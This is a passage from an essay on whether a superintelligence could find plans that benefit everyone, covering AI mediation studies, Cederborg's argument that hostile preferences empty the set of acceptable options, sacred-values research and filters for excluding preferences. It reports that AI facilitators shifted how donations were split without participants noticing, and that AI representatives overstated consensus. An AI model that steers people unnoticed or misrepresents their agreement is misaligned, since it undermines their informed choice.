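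The simulated gains were fairly robust to mistakes. When 40% of the chosen projects turned out to cost more than they were worth, 78% of people still gained on average, compared with 87% when only 1% did. The gains were less robust when people who had gained from one project became more likely to gain from the next. Zerbe and Scott conclude that consistent benefit-cost analysis is likely to benefit everyone. Their results better support the "almost" in the paper's title, since benefiting 90% of the world's population would leave out 820 million people.

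After 100 random, uncorrelated decisions, 3.5 million people would be behind, but an AI that could identify them could choose the next decisions to suit them. Zerbe and Scott suggest that governments do something similar. They also argue that paying the losers from each project separately often costs more than the project gains, because officials have to find the losers and measure what they lost. A package spreads that work over many projects, and an AI might do that work cheaply.

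Better forecasts could also make agreement harder. While nobody knows how a package will affect them personally, everyone might vote for it as a gamble with good odds, just as Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree on a constitution. Once the AI can tell Chloe that she will lose from it, she has a reason to refuse.

### Trades between moral views

A package can also contain changes in how people behave. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed such trades in behaviour in a 2015 article, *Moral Trade*. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both then think the world is a better place. The trade works without either persuading the other, because each gives up something that matters less to them than what they get.

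This extends the argument to some disagreements that growth alone can't settle. A majority that cared little about the welfare of digital minds, for example, could agree to protect them in return for something it wanted more. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many reasons for trade to survive in a very advanced society. Groups may want different places or natural resources, differ in how soon they want things, or disagree about how much risk to take. Superintelligent advisers would remove one common reason for trade, which is that people expect different things to happen. But they could search for deals on everybody's behalf and draw up contracts that nobody could break.

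Sometimes two groups can use the same resources at the same time. For example, hedonists, who value only pleasure, and people who chiefly value wisdom could together create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good.

Suppose each group controls half of all resources and values them linearly. Working separately, each achieves 50% of its maximum, which is what it could achieve with all the resources. Suppose also that the joint society would contain 90% as much bliss as a purely hedonist one of the same size, and 80% as much wisdom as one devoted to wisdom. If both groups put all their resources into the joint society, the hedonists rise from 50% to 90% of their maximum and the others from 50% to 80%. In general, if a joint society achieves a fraction a of one view's maximum and b of the other's, it can make both groups better off only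 if a + b is greater than 1.

Linear views will often fail this test. Someone who wants as much bliss as possible may come to want the very specific arrangement of matter that produces the most bliss per unit of energy, and a society designed for both bliss and wisdom may produce only a small fraction as much bliss. If this hybrid achieves 5% of each maximum, the people who want bliss and the people who want wisdom would both do better by splitting the resources equally and pursuing their own goals. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each group gets from an equal split.

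Trade can do much more when one side is easily satisfied. If 990 of 1,000 galaxies belonged to a group that would be content with one, and the other 10 to a group that always wants more, the first could give up 989 for almost any small favour, leaving the second with nearly a hundred times as much as before. Two linear groups have no such surplus, because each values every additional galaxy as much as the last. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to help least between such groups, though they allow that some hybrids might still work.

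Having similar values doesn't necessarily help people trade. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods at once.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main worry about bargaining is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he pays her. Giving Bob a veto over the AI's actions does not stop Alice from acting herself. If the AI then took the mistreatment as its baseline, paying Alice to stop would count as a Pareto improvement, and others would have a reason to copy her. A search for acceptable deals therefore needs a baseline that excludes harms that people cause to be paid to stop.

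### What AI mediators have achieved

The experiments so far involve small groups and fairly modest requests. The best known is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

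Each member of a group wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. Members then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised drafts for another vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The system therefore succeeded mainly by predicting what people would accept, much as the argument for directed search would suggest.

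Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained and paid for success but were not professionals. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% before the discussions to 38.6% afterwards, and two other sets showed similar shifts. In a separate experiment, people saw each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not increase. Mediation therefore seems to have caused the increase, although human mediators may have had a similar effect in the rounds they won.

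Even so, more than 60% of these five-person groups remained divided. If results in different groups are independent, the chance that ten groups would all be unanimous is 0.386^10, or about one in 14,000, and even then the groups might disagree with one another. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions but did not move on Brexit.

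Agreeing to a statement is also much easier than agreeing to a plan. As Tessler, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge, people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A plan has to choose between incompatible outcomes, such as draining a marsh or keeping it flooded, and careful wording can't remove that choice.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the machine's voting rule because it can override a large minority to please a slight majority. They propose giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the people could block a statement if all its members preferred the same 70% of the available statements to it. To find a statement that survives these vetoes, their method generates many statements and then picks people at random, one at a time. Each person strikes out the remaining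 statement they like least, until only one is left.

The number of statements needed depends on the margin of error but not on the size of the population. By Chooi and colleagues' formula, a margin of 1% and a reliability of 99% require about 1.6 million statements. About 460 would be enough to include an acceptable one with the same reliability. Most of the effort goes into identifying it, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For an AI that can easily generate plans, the main difficulty may therefore be learning what people think of them.

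The method scales well because it requires much less than unanimity. One person among 8.2 billion could block a statement only if they ranked it in roughly the worst 8.2-billionth of those available. Reducing the margin of error to one person's share would take about 3 × 10^22 statements, and each person would have to strike out nearly 4 trillion of them. Even then, the method would protect people only from the options they liked least, and would not guarantee that anyone was better off than at the baseline.

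The evidence from decisions about money is more mixed. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over how $7,200 was spent. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they had little room to do so, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after its discussion. The facilitators were also small models from 2025, so stronger ones might do better.

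The facilitators did change where some of the money went. One charity's share was up to 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without a facilitator, apparently because the AI repeated unusual suggestions and made them seem more reasonable. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. If people can like a process that influences them without their noticing, a vote in favour is weaker evidence that they got what they wanted.

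Actual disputes are closer to the problem a superintelligence would face. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with inexperienced human mediators. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more and proposed significantly more trade-offs, which a search for packages requires. They also seemed to help people gain more in disputes with a lot to gain from trade-offs, but that result was only marginally significant.

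A further problem is that billions of people would have to read the proposals and respond to them. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on mediated deliberation and proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives a reason for caution. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's first answer. In the matched comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. A logic puzzle differs from a dispute about values, but if AI representatives also agreed too readily in a world vote, they would accept plans that the people they represented would have refused.

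## The argument that no option can satisfy everyone

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, argues that in a population of billions, no option is acceptable to everyone, so a search can't find one. He thinks two people with certain moral convictions are enough to rule out everything a superintelligence could do, including doing nothing. He developed the argument in reply to Dalrymple, who hoped to find plans that everybody would be better off with than in a world without superintelligence.

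### Dalrymple's proposal

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple (2023) sketches how his research programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with thirteen problems, most of them technical. The thirteenth is an ethical duty to propose plans that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", judged both by the citizens' own standards and by an impersonal measure of well-being. Dalrymple also wants such plans because engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals.

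Dalrymple's method is to collect everyone's aims and search for a Nash bargaining solution. Each person i gives each option x a score u_i(x), and has a fallback score d_i, which is what they can expect if bargaining fails. The solution is the option that maximises (u_1(x) − d_1) × (u_2(x) − d_2) × …, the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. If even one person gains nothing, the product is zero, so the method favours options that share the gains. For the fallback, he chose a "random dictator", a lottery whose winner decides alone.

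The marsh example shows why the fallback matters. If Ana, Ben and Chloe drew lots and the winner could choose any row of the table, Ana and Ben would each drain the marsh without paying Chloe, and Chloe would have it drained and take the payment. If the scores measure how strongly each person feels, Chloe's average across the three possible winners is 3, compared with 4 today. With this lottery as the fallback, a bargain could therefore leave her worse off than she is now and still count as a gain for her.

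Cederborg objected, in a comment on the post, that people who would use a win to hurt others could extract enormous concessions in advance. Dalrymple replied that he had meant a dictator who only picks which Pareto improvement to carry out, with a world without superintelligence as the baseline. The dictator could not choose to hurt heretics, since that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI. With life today as the baseline, whoever won the marsh lottery would have to drain the marsh and pay Chloe.

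Cederborg accepted that this removed the danger he had described. He then argued that it removed every other option as well.

### Two people who rule out everything

In Cederborg's first version of the argument, Gregg and Jeff are both committed to punishing heretics, but they define heresy differently, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Any change that improves somebody's life therefore makes the world worse by Gregg's or Jeff's standards. In comments under Dalrymple's post, Cederborg adds that the argument requires both men to be impossible to buy off, even with influence over the far future.

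A later version needs less extreme people. Bob believes that anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics, and that it is unethical if it fails to. He considers Dave a heretic. The argument then needs only two preferences:

- Bob would rather have no superintelligence than one that leaves Dave unpunished.
- Dave would rather have no superintelligence than one that punishes him.

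Every superintelligence either punishes Dave or doesn't. If it does, Dave is worse off than at the baseline, and if it doesn't, Bob is. So no option with a superintelligence in it is a Pareto improvement, whatever else it contains. In the random search described earlier, a thousand people with opposed tastes made success astronomically unlikely. Bob's and Dave's preferences make it impossible, however many plans an AI examines and however intelligent it is.

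Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* therefore calls the proposal incoherent, because it asks people's representatives to choose from a list that is always empty. Even inaction isn't on the list, because an AI that exists and does nothing still neglects what Bob sees as its duty.

The logic is sound, so any disagreement has to be about the two preferences. The one thing they leave open is what counts as punishment. If Bob would settle for a public reprimand, and Dave would accept one in return for a cure for his arthritis, they can agree. The argument works only if the mildest punishment Bob would accept is worse than the harshest one Dave would accept in any package. Cederborg has in mind people who believe heretics deserve eternal torture, which leaves little room for compromise.

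He insists that each of Bob's attitudes is common. Most people think some roles carry duties, as a firefighter's does at a burning building. Many would call a man deeply unethical if he watched a serious crime and didn't bother to phone the police. Plenty of people want wrongdoers punished, and plenty care who holds power for reasons unrelated to their own gain. Bob combines these attitudes and holds them more rigidly than his neighbours do.

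The argument also does not require anyone to wish another person harm. In this it goes further than the economist Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox", a related conflict over preferences about other people's private choices. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. New Kingdom builders once made a temple from the stones of an older one, and the new temple later fell too. Intef thinks that anyone with the power must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Hardly anybody else would mind either way. But there is only one set of stones, and each man regards an AI that makes the wrong choice as unfit to decide the world's future.

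### Whether cake can pay for the offence

A commenter who debated this at length with Cederborg began with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have one piece of cake. One button makes another piece each time it is pressed, up to twenty times, and a second button tortures heretics. A heretic's score is the cake they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's score is the cake he gets, plus the torture the heretics suffer, minus the cake they get.

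Suppose the group makes twenty pieces and gives one to each of the nine heretics and eleven to the fanatic. Each heretic is one ahead, and the fanatic is two ahead, because he gains eleven but minds the nine that went to the heretics. Everyone is better off without anyone pressing the second button, though the commenter admits that the split isn't especially fair.

The example still works if the fanatic is more spiteful. Suppose he minds each piece that goes to a heretic k times as much as he enjoys a piece of his own. He still gains as long as he gets more than k pieces for every one of theirs, so the heretics can have any share of the new cake below 1/(1 + k). That limit is one half when k = 1 and about a thousandth when k = 1,000. A Pareto improvement exists even then, though the heretics' share is very small.

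A second fanatic can make unanimous agreement impossible. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each count everyone else, including each other, as heretics, both with k = 1. If Gregg gets g new pieces, Jeff gets j and everyone else gets h between them, Gregg's score changes by g − j − h and Jeff's by j − g − h. The two changes add up to −2h, so if anyone else gets anything, Gregg or Jeff must lose. If nobody else does, the only way to avoid a loss for either man is to split the new pieces equally, which leaves both scores unchanged. The set is therefore empty, even though either man could be won over with enough new pieces if he were the only fanatic.

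Cederborg himself raises a different objection, which is that cake cannot compensate for the offence at all. The fanatic in the example minds how much the heretics eat but has nothing against whoever is pressing the buttons. Bob, by contrast, objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and it would still be doing so however much cake it sent him.

Let v(c) be the value to Bob of c pieces of cake, and subtract M from his score if an unethical AI is in charge. Extra cake compensates him only if it raises v(c) by more than M. If his preferences are linear, enough cake always does this. If they are logarithmic, the amount needed grows exponentially with M. When M equals the value of ten doublings of his cake, compensating him would take his whole equal share of a thousandfold expansion of the world economy. When M equals the value of 42 doublings, it would take about half of everything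 the expanded economy produced. If v levels off before it has risen by M, no amount of cake is enough, and Bob's preference is non-compensable, meaning that no benefit of another kind can make up for its violation.

This last case is awkward for the argument from abundance, which relies on satiable preferences, because offering more resources can't win over someone who already has all he wants of them. Bob's objection only has to matter more to him than the best life he could imagine for himself; it doesn't have to be infinitely strong.

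Cederborg denies that Bob is an absolutist about everything. Bob may think that a sincere apology or a large enough payment can make up for most wrongs. But some acts permanently define a person. Someone who has committed a murder remains a murderer, whatever good he does later, and Bob judges the AI in the same way. This comparison supports less than Cederborg needs, because it shows only that Bob will never change his verdict, and people live contentedly under leaders they consider permanently disgraced. The argument depends mainly on Bob's further conviction that life under such an AI would be worse than having no superintelligence at all.

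### Whether Bob might come round

The commenter also questioned whether Bob's position makes sense, since heretics already go unpunished, as they would under an AI that left them alone, and fanatics and heretics trade with each other every day. Cederborg answered that both worlds contain unpunished heretics, but only one has an unethical AI in charge. Bob's position seems consistent, because a person can be resigned to crimes nobody can stop and still be furious with an official who could stop them and won't.

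Another reply was that Bob might change his mind. The version of the proposal under discussion uses people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. The commenter put the chance that Bob would then give up his views at 20%. Cederborg answered that new facts correct mistaken beliefs, whereas Bob's view is a value, and that everyone like Bob would have to change, since one holdout would prevent unanimity. If the 20% applied independently to each of ten such people, the chance that all ten would change their minds would be about one in 10 million. It would stay near 20% only if a single discovery, such as a moral truth that nobody could reasonably reject, would change all their minds.

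One could design the reflection process to reliably make Bob harmless. Cederborg opposes this because the resulting values would be attributed to Bob but would be someone else's.

The commenter then looked for options Bob had not thought of. If the AI built a successor that was unable to punish Dave, the successor might have no duty to punish him. Or the AI could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each improving the world a little without controlling it. The commenter thought it 50% likely that Bob would accept some option of this kind. Cederborg replied that choosing to build something that can't punish is just another way of not punishing, and that filling the world with new AIs certainly decides the world's fate.

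Each of these answers adds a condition to Bob's views, and presumably fewer people meet all the conditions than meet any one of them. But no option is acceptable to everyone as long as each has at least one objector, and the objectors can be different people. One person could refuse the successor and another the many small AIs.

The commenter was most hopeful about the representatives, and gave 80% odds that minds with unlimited time and knowledge would come up with something ingenious. Cederborg replied that the AI works out the list of Pareto improvements first, and the representatives bargain only over what is on it. Nobody is responsible for making sure the list isn't empty. If the representatives could stretch the definition of a Pareto improvement to add options, those acting for fanatics could stretch it too, and people like Dave would lose the protection the rule was meant to give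 them.

If the three estimates are treated as independent, multiplying them gives an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) that people like Bob leave no Pareto improvements. The commenter's own overall estimate was 20%, which they thought was high enough to justify more research, though they warned that none of the numbers was very stable.

The commenter later conceded the central point, that Bob's objection succeeds if the baseline is a world without superintelligence, because he minds the AI's existence even if all it ever does is bake one cake. They suggested using a different baseline, which is whatever would happen if the AI already existed and took no action. Bob could then no longer complain that somebody had built it. Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who agrees with the first except that he doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This Bob accepts the new baseline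 but objects once the AI acts. The commenter found him less convincing than the first Bob, and many readers will too.

The choice of baseline also affects how extreme an objector has to be. If life without superintelligence would go on much as it does now, Bob only has to turn down riches he has never had. If another group would otherwise build an AI that kills everyone, he has to prefer that everyone die, including himself. Cederborg suggests that even then, Intef and Ahmose might both object, because they would rather see an accident destroy the stones and the human race than see an AI deliberately use the stones for the wrong temple. Such people are possible, but they must be far rarer than those who would rather keep the world as it is.

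The commenter still hoped that having more options would help, given how many stars a superintelligence could reach, but it can't help with a pair like Bob and Dave. By the end the commenter agreed that sufficiently hostile preferences make an empty set very likely, and had turned to rules for excluding such preferences. Dalrymple avoids the problem more simply because he only asked for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, whereas a unanimity rule doesn't allow approximations.

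### Values that people refuse to sell

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to weigh it against money or other material benefits. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students facing unrealistic choices, found that the idea of such a trade angered people, but that they could often be brought to compromise. Some researchers concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred" and that people would give way if offered enough.

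Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people with a real stake in the conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises on offer. Some also said that no benefit to their people could justify accepting them. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

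The researchers showed each participant one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. The first was a bare compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives four of the six sets of deals.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
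| Settlers | Israel recognises the refugees' right of return as legitimate, but admits none | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
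| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The participants who merely had strong preferences opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit, as an economist would expect. But adding money or peace made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The symbolic concessions calmed them, even though the concessions added no material value and participants didn't think they made the deal more likely to succeed. The concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among the students, and reduced intense support for a violent response by about three quarters among the settlers.

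This is good evidence that increasing the payment can make agreement harder, but weaker evidence that no payment would ever be enough. A billion dollars a year comes to about $140 for each Israeli, whereas an equal share of a thousandfold expansion would multiply everything they have. The offer of lasting peace was much larger and also backfired, which counts against the idea that the bribes were too small. But the researchers measured anger and support for violence. They did not ask anyone to sign an agreement or keep raising the offer until someone accepted.

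Atran has since reported the same backfire effect in studies with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians (Library of Social Science, 2018). In an excerpt in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he says the effect appears for religious matters, such as Shariah law, and for causes that began as secular, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. The range of countries is impressive, but the work comes from Atran and his collaborators, and he says only that incentives "can backfire".

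The finding about symbolic concessions is more encouraging for option search. It suggests that people may compromise on a sacred value, but only in return for a symbolic concession. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government of the time, who said that Israel should apologise for 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod draw on historical cases, surveys and interviews with leaders to suggest ways of describing a dispute so that a settlement no longer looks like a betrayal. The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* quotes Atran as saying that sacred values "provide surprising opportunities for resolution". A superintelligence might be very good at finding these opportunities.

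A superintelligence could not make the concessions itself, though. An apology from Israel matters to Hamad because it comes from Israel, and a machine can't apologize on Israel's behalf. The other side also has to be willing, and in these experiments its concession concerned something that it held sacred too. In Bob and Dave's case, Dave might have to confess publicly that he was wrong about God. If he objects on principle to being treated as a heretic, he may find that harder than giving up money. Even where symbolic concessions worked, they only made people less hostile, while a unanimity rule needs their consent.

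### The most extreme person among billions

Bob wants heretics punished because they deserve it, whether or not the punishment deters anyone. Milder forms of this attitude are common. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with "meaning and justice" than with what the violence would achieve.

Surveys of religious belief give only a rough idea of how many people are like Bob. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Christianity Today (2021), 53% of Americans saw hell as a place of psychological and physical suffering. But someone who expects God to punish the wicked may not want a machine to do it, and may think it blasphemous for a machine to try.

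In a recent online survey, researchers asked people in several countries more directly whether they agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it. They counted respondents as consistent supporters only if they agreed, chose "forever" from eleven options for how long the punishment should last, and thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met a test of this kind, and the share in China seems to have been somewhat higher. The strict definition makes it unlikely that random clicking explains the result. Still, agreeing required no sacrifice, and nobody asked these people whether they would give up a cure for their child's illness to see the punishment carried out.

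No survey of this size could settle whether Bob exists. If nobody in a random sample of 1,084 people holds a view, the usual rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,084 people in the population hold it. Up to 23 million people worldwide could still hold it. By the same rule, lowering that limit to one person would take a sample three times the world's population.

Guessing how common each of Bob's traits is doesn't settle whether anyone like him exists either. Suppose he needs five independent traits: he believes in the duty to punish, he never revises his verdict on an AI that neglects it, he cares who is in charge as an end in itself, he ranks this above anything he could receive, and he would still think so after long reflection. If one person in a hundred has each trait, the expected number of Bobs among 8.2 billion people is 0.82, and the chance of at least one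 is 56%. If one in ten has each trait, the expected number is 82,000. If one in a thousand does, there is almost certainly no Bob. The traits probably go together, which would raise the expected number in all three cases, but no evidence so far shows which case is closest to the truth.

An actual vote would be even harder to pass, because under a unanimity rule a no from someone who was joking, confused or not paying attention would still count as a veto. The survey about hell began with 2,980 respondents, and its designers excluded nearly two thirds of them for failing checks on the quality of their answers.

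## The argument for setting some preferences aside

Some philosophers and economists would screen people's preferences, much as the survey about hell screened out careless answers. Most of them were asking how a government should add up its citizens' gains and losses, but their proposals also suggest a way to make a unanimity rule workable. Perhaps everyone could agree if certain preferences didn't count, or if people came to want different things.

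Suppose Ruth keeps the Sabbath. Her neighbour Sam, who has left her congregation, runs his carpentry workshop on Saturdays. An AI proposes a plan that would make them both far richer and leave Sam free to work whenever he likes. Ruth refuses, for four reasons:

- The noise of Sam's saw disturbs her prayers.
- She fears that he is damning himself.
- She believes that nobody should work on the Sabbath, even silently and out of sight.
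- She resents him for leaving, and would enjoy seeing his business fail.

A quieter saw would solve the noise problem. Ruth's other three reasons are other-regarding preferences, and if none of them counted, she would have no reason left to refuse.

### Leaving out malice

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi judged policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences on average. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he insists that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person, but he would leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the calculation. Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that Harsanyi excludes them because our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, which can't oblige anyone to help Ruth ruin Sam out of spite. Ruth remains a member of the moral community, but her wish for Sam to fail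 isn't counted.

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls setting some preferences aside "laundering" them. In his 1986 essay *Laundering preferences*, he points out that someone who looks only at the amount of satisfaction can't distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. He also argues that when a society chooses to decide by combining everyone's preferences, that choice already limits the kinds of preference it can count.

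Not all utilitarians think a filter is necessary. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare defends utilitarianism mainly by keeping highly unusual cases out of the argument, and he thinks it most unlikely that a sadist's pleasure would ever outweigh his victims' suffering. Chang replies that if the victims are few enough and the bigots numerous enough, the total will favour the bigots. Hare's defence is even weaker under a unanimity rule, because a single sadist can veto a plan, and unusual cases are bound to turn up among 8.2 billion people.

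Harsanyi's filter removes only Ruth's resentment. She can still refuse on principle, and so can anyone who wants heretics punished out of duty rather than malice. Excluding malice therefore discards little that most people would defend, but everyone who objects on principle can still veto an agreement.

### Leaving out all views about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude much more. He distinguishes a personal preference, which is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, which is about the goods and opportunities that other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, and also because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only the personal preference, so in Ruth's case he would count only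 her preference about the noise.

We can write Ruth's overall preference as u = p + e, where p is the personal part and e is the external part. Dworkin's filter removes e. Suppose the plan raises p by 6, because Ruth gets richer, and lowers e by 10, because Sam can do as he likes. Ruth is 4 worse off by her own preferences, but she is 6 better off after the filter is applied. We could call the plan a laundered improvement, but it is not a Pareto improvement.

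Improvements for everyone are much easier to find when they are judged only by people's preferences about their own lives, which are the preferences Dworkin's filter keeps. The argument from search worked best when nobody minded what others received, and the filter would extend it to people who care intensely about how others live.

Dworkin's reason is equality. Suppose Sam and a more popular carpenter want the last workshop in town equally badly. Ten neighbours have no use for a workshop, but each wants the popular carpenter to get it, a fifth as strongly as he wants it himself. Counting the neighbours' wishes makes the popular carpenter's claim three times as strong as Sam's, so Sam loses because people like him less. Dworkin called this double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the neighbours would be undercounting, and so would deny them equal respect.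 Chang agrees that the charge of double counting only works if we have already decided that the neighbours' wishes shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument.

Dworkin's better argument is about the content of external preferences. A Nazi wants Jewish people's preferences to count for less, and a theory that weighs everyone equally can't treat that as one more taste to satisfy, because the theory implies that the Nazi is wrong. Chang doesn't think counting it would be a contradiction, since one can believe a view is false and still give weight to people's wish to see it put into practice. But governments would then have to sacrifice some people's own interests to popular views that the governments themselves consider baseless.

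This argument is weaker against Ruth than against the Nazi. She doesn't think Sam is worth less than she is, and she holds herself to the same law. Setting her principle aside requires accepting that nobody's moral views about how others live should count, even if those views apply equally to everyone.

Dworkin's filter can also exclude Ruth's moral views about her own life. He would exclude even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because that wish depends on a moral theory. By the same logic, an AI might treat Ruth's day of rest as lost income and try to correct it. Chang therefore proposes excluding people's moral views only when they concern other people's lives. Ruth could then ask Sam to keep his shutters closed while he works on Saturdays, but she couldn't ask him to stop working.

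The boundary is easy to exploit, though. Ruth could say that all she wants for herself is to live in a street where people keep the Sabbath. As Chang notes, Dworkin never defines a "good", and under a broad enough definition every external preference becomes personal. The filter may not apply to some objectors at all. Cederborg's two Egyptians disagree about what to do with some old stones, and neither man's preference is obviously about what anyone else gets.

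### When the filter overrides a real agreement

A filter can also block things that everyone wants. Chang retells Amartya Sen's 1970 example, in which a prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's embarrassment at having to read it even more.

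| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 1 | 3 |
| The prude reads it | 2 | 1 |
| The lewd man reads it | 3 | 2 |

If only personal preferences count, the lewd man should have the book, because he wants to read it and the prude doesn't. But both men would rather the prude read it instead. An AI that considered only laundered preferences would refuse a deal that everyone affected had asked for.

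The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights, a solution Chang defends. The filter then only stops people from using their external preferences against someone who objects, so the two men can make their deal. Under a unanimity rule that worked this way, an AI could act either when everyone really accepts a change or when the only objections rest on external preferences.

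Those two permissions can lead in a circle. If nobody is reading the book, giving it to the lewd man passes the filter. Both men then accept handing it to the prude. But taking it away from the prude, so that nobody is reading it again, also passes the filter, since he personally doesn't want to read it and the lewd man isn't reading it either way. The prude's agreement has to bind him to prevent this. Sen doubted that anyone could make sure the prude really read the book, but a superintelligence probably could.

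### Cederborg's rule

For an AI that gets its goals from billions of people, Cederborg has suggested a rule that keeps kind preferences. The AI may take a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. Without a rule like this, the AI could adopt other people's wishes about Steve through a process that he has no influence over, and he would have no reason to expect the AI to help him rather than hurt him. Cederborg considers this kind of influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient. Everyone could have the same protection, so the rule doesn't give Steve special treatment.

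Hostile people have an advantage in bargaining when the fallback is a random-dictator lottery, as Cederborg pointed out to Dalrymple. Suppose that 99% of people would use a win to create a heaven worth 1 to each of them, and the other 1% would create a hell worth −100 to each of the 99%. The lottery's expected value for an ordinary person is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 99% would do better to give the hostile 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create a hell. Under Cederborg's rule, the wish to create a hell would not count, so it would give no one a bargaining advantage.

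The table shows which of Ruth's reasons would survive each filter, assuming that Sam has bought a quieter saw.

| Ruth's reason | Harsanyi's filter | Dworkin's filter | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for Sam's soul | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts, if saving his soul is for his good |
| Belief that nobody should work on the Sabbath | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, if it is about Sam |
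| Resentment | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Can Ruth still block the plan? | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Both conditions in the last column are hard to settle. Ruth sincerely believes that a day of rest would save Sam from damnation, so if her idea of his well-being counts, the rule lets her interfere out of kindness. Inquisitors have claimed to act for the good of the heretic's soul. If Sam's own idea counts, the first half of the rule adds little to the second, because he would usually approve of such concern anyway.

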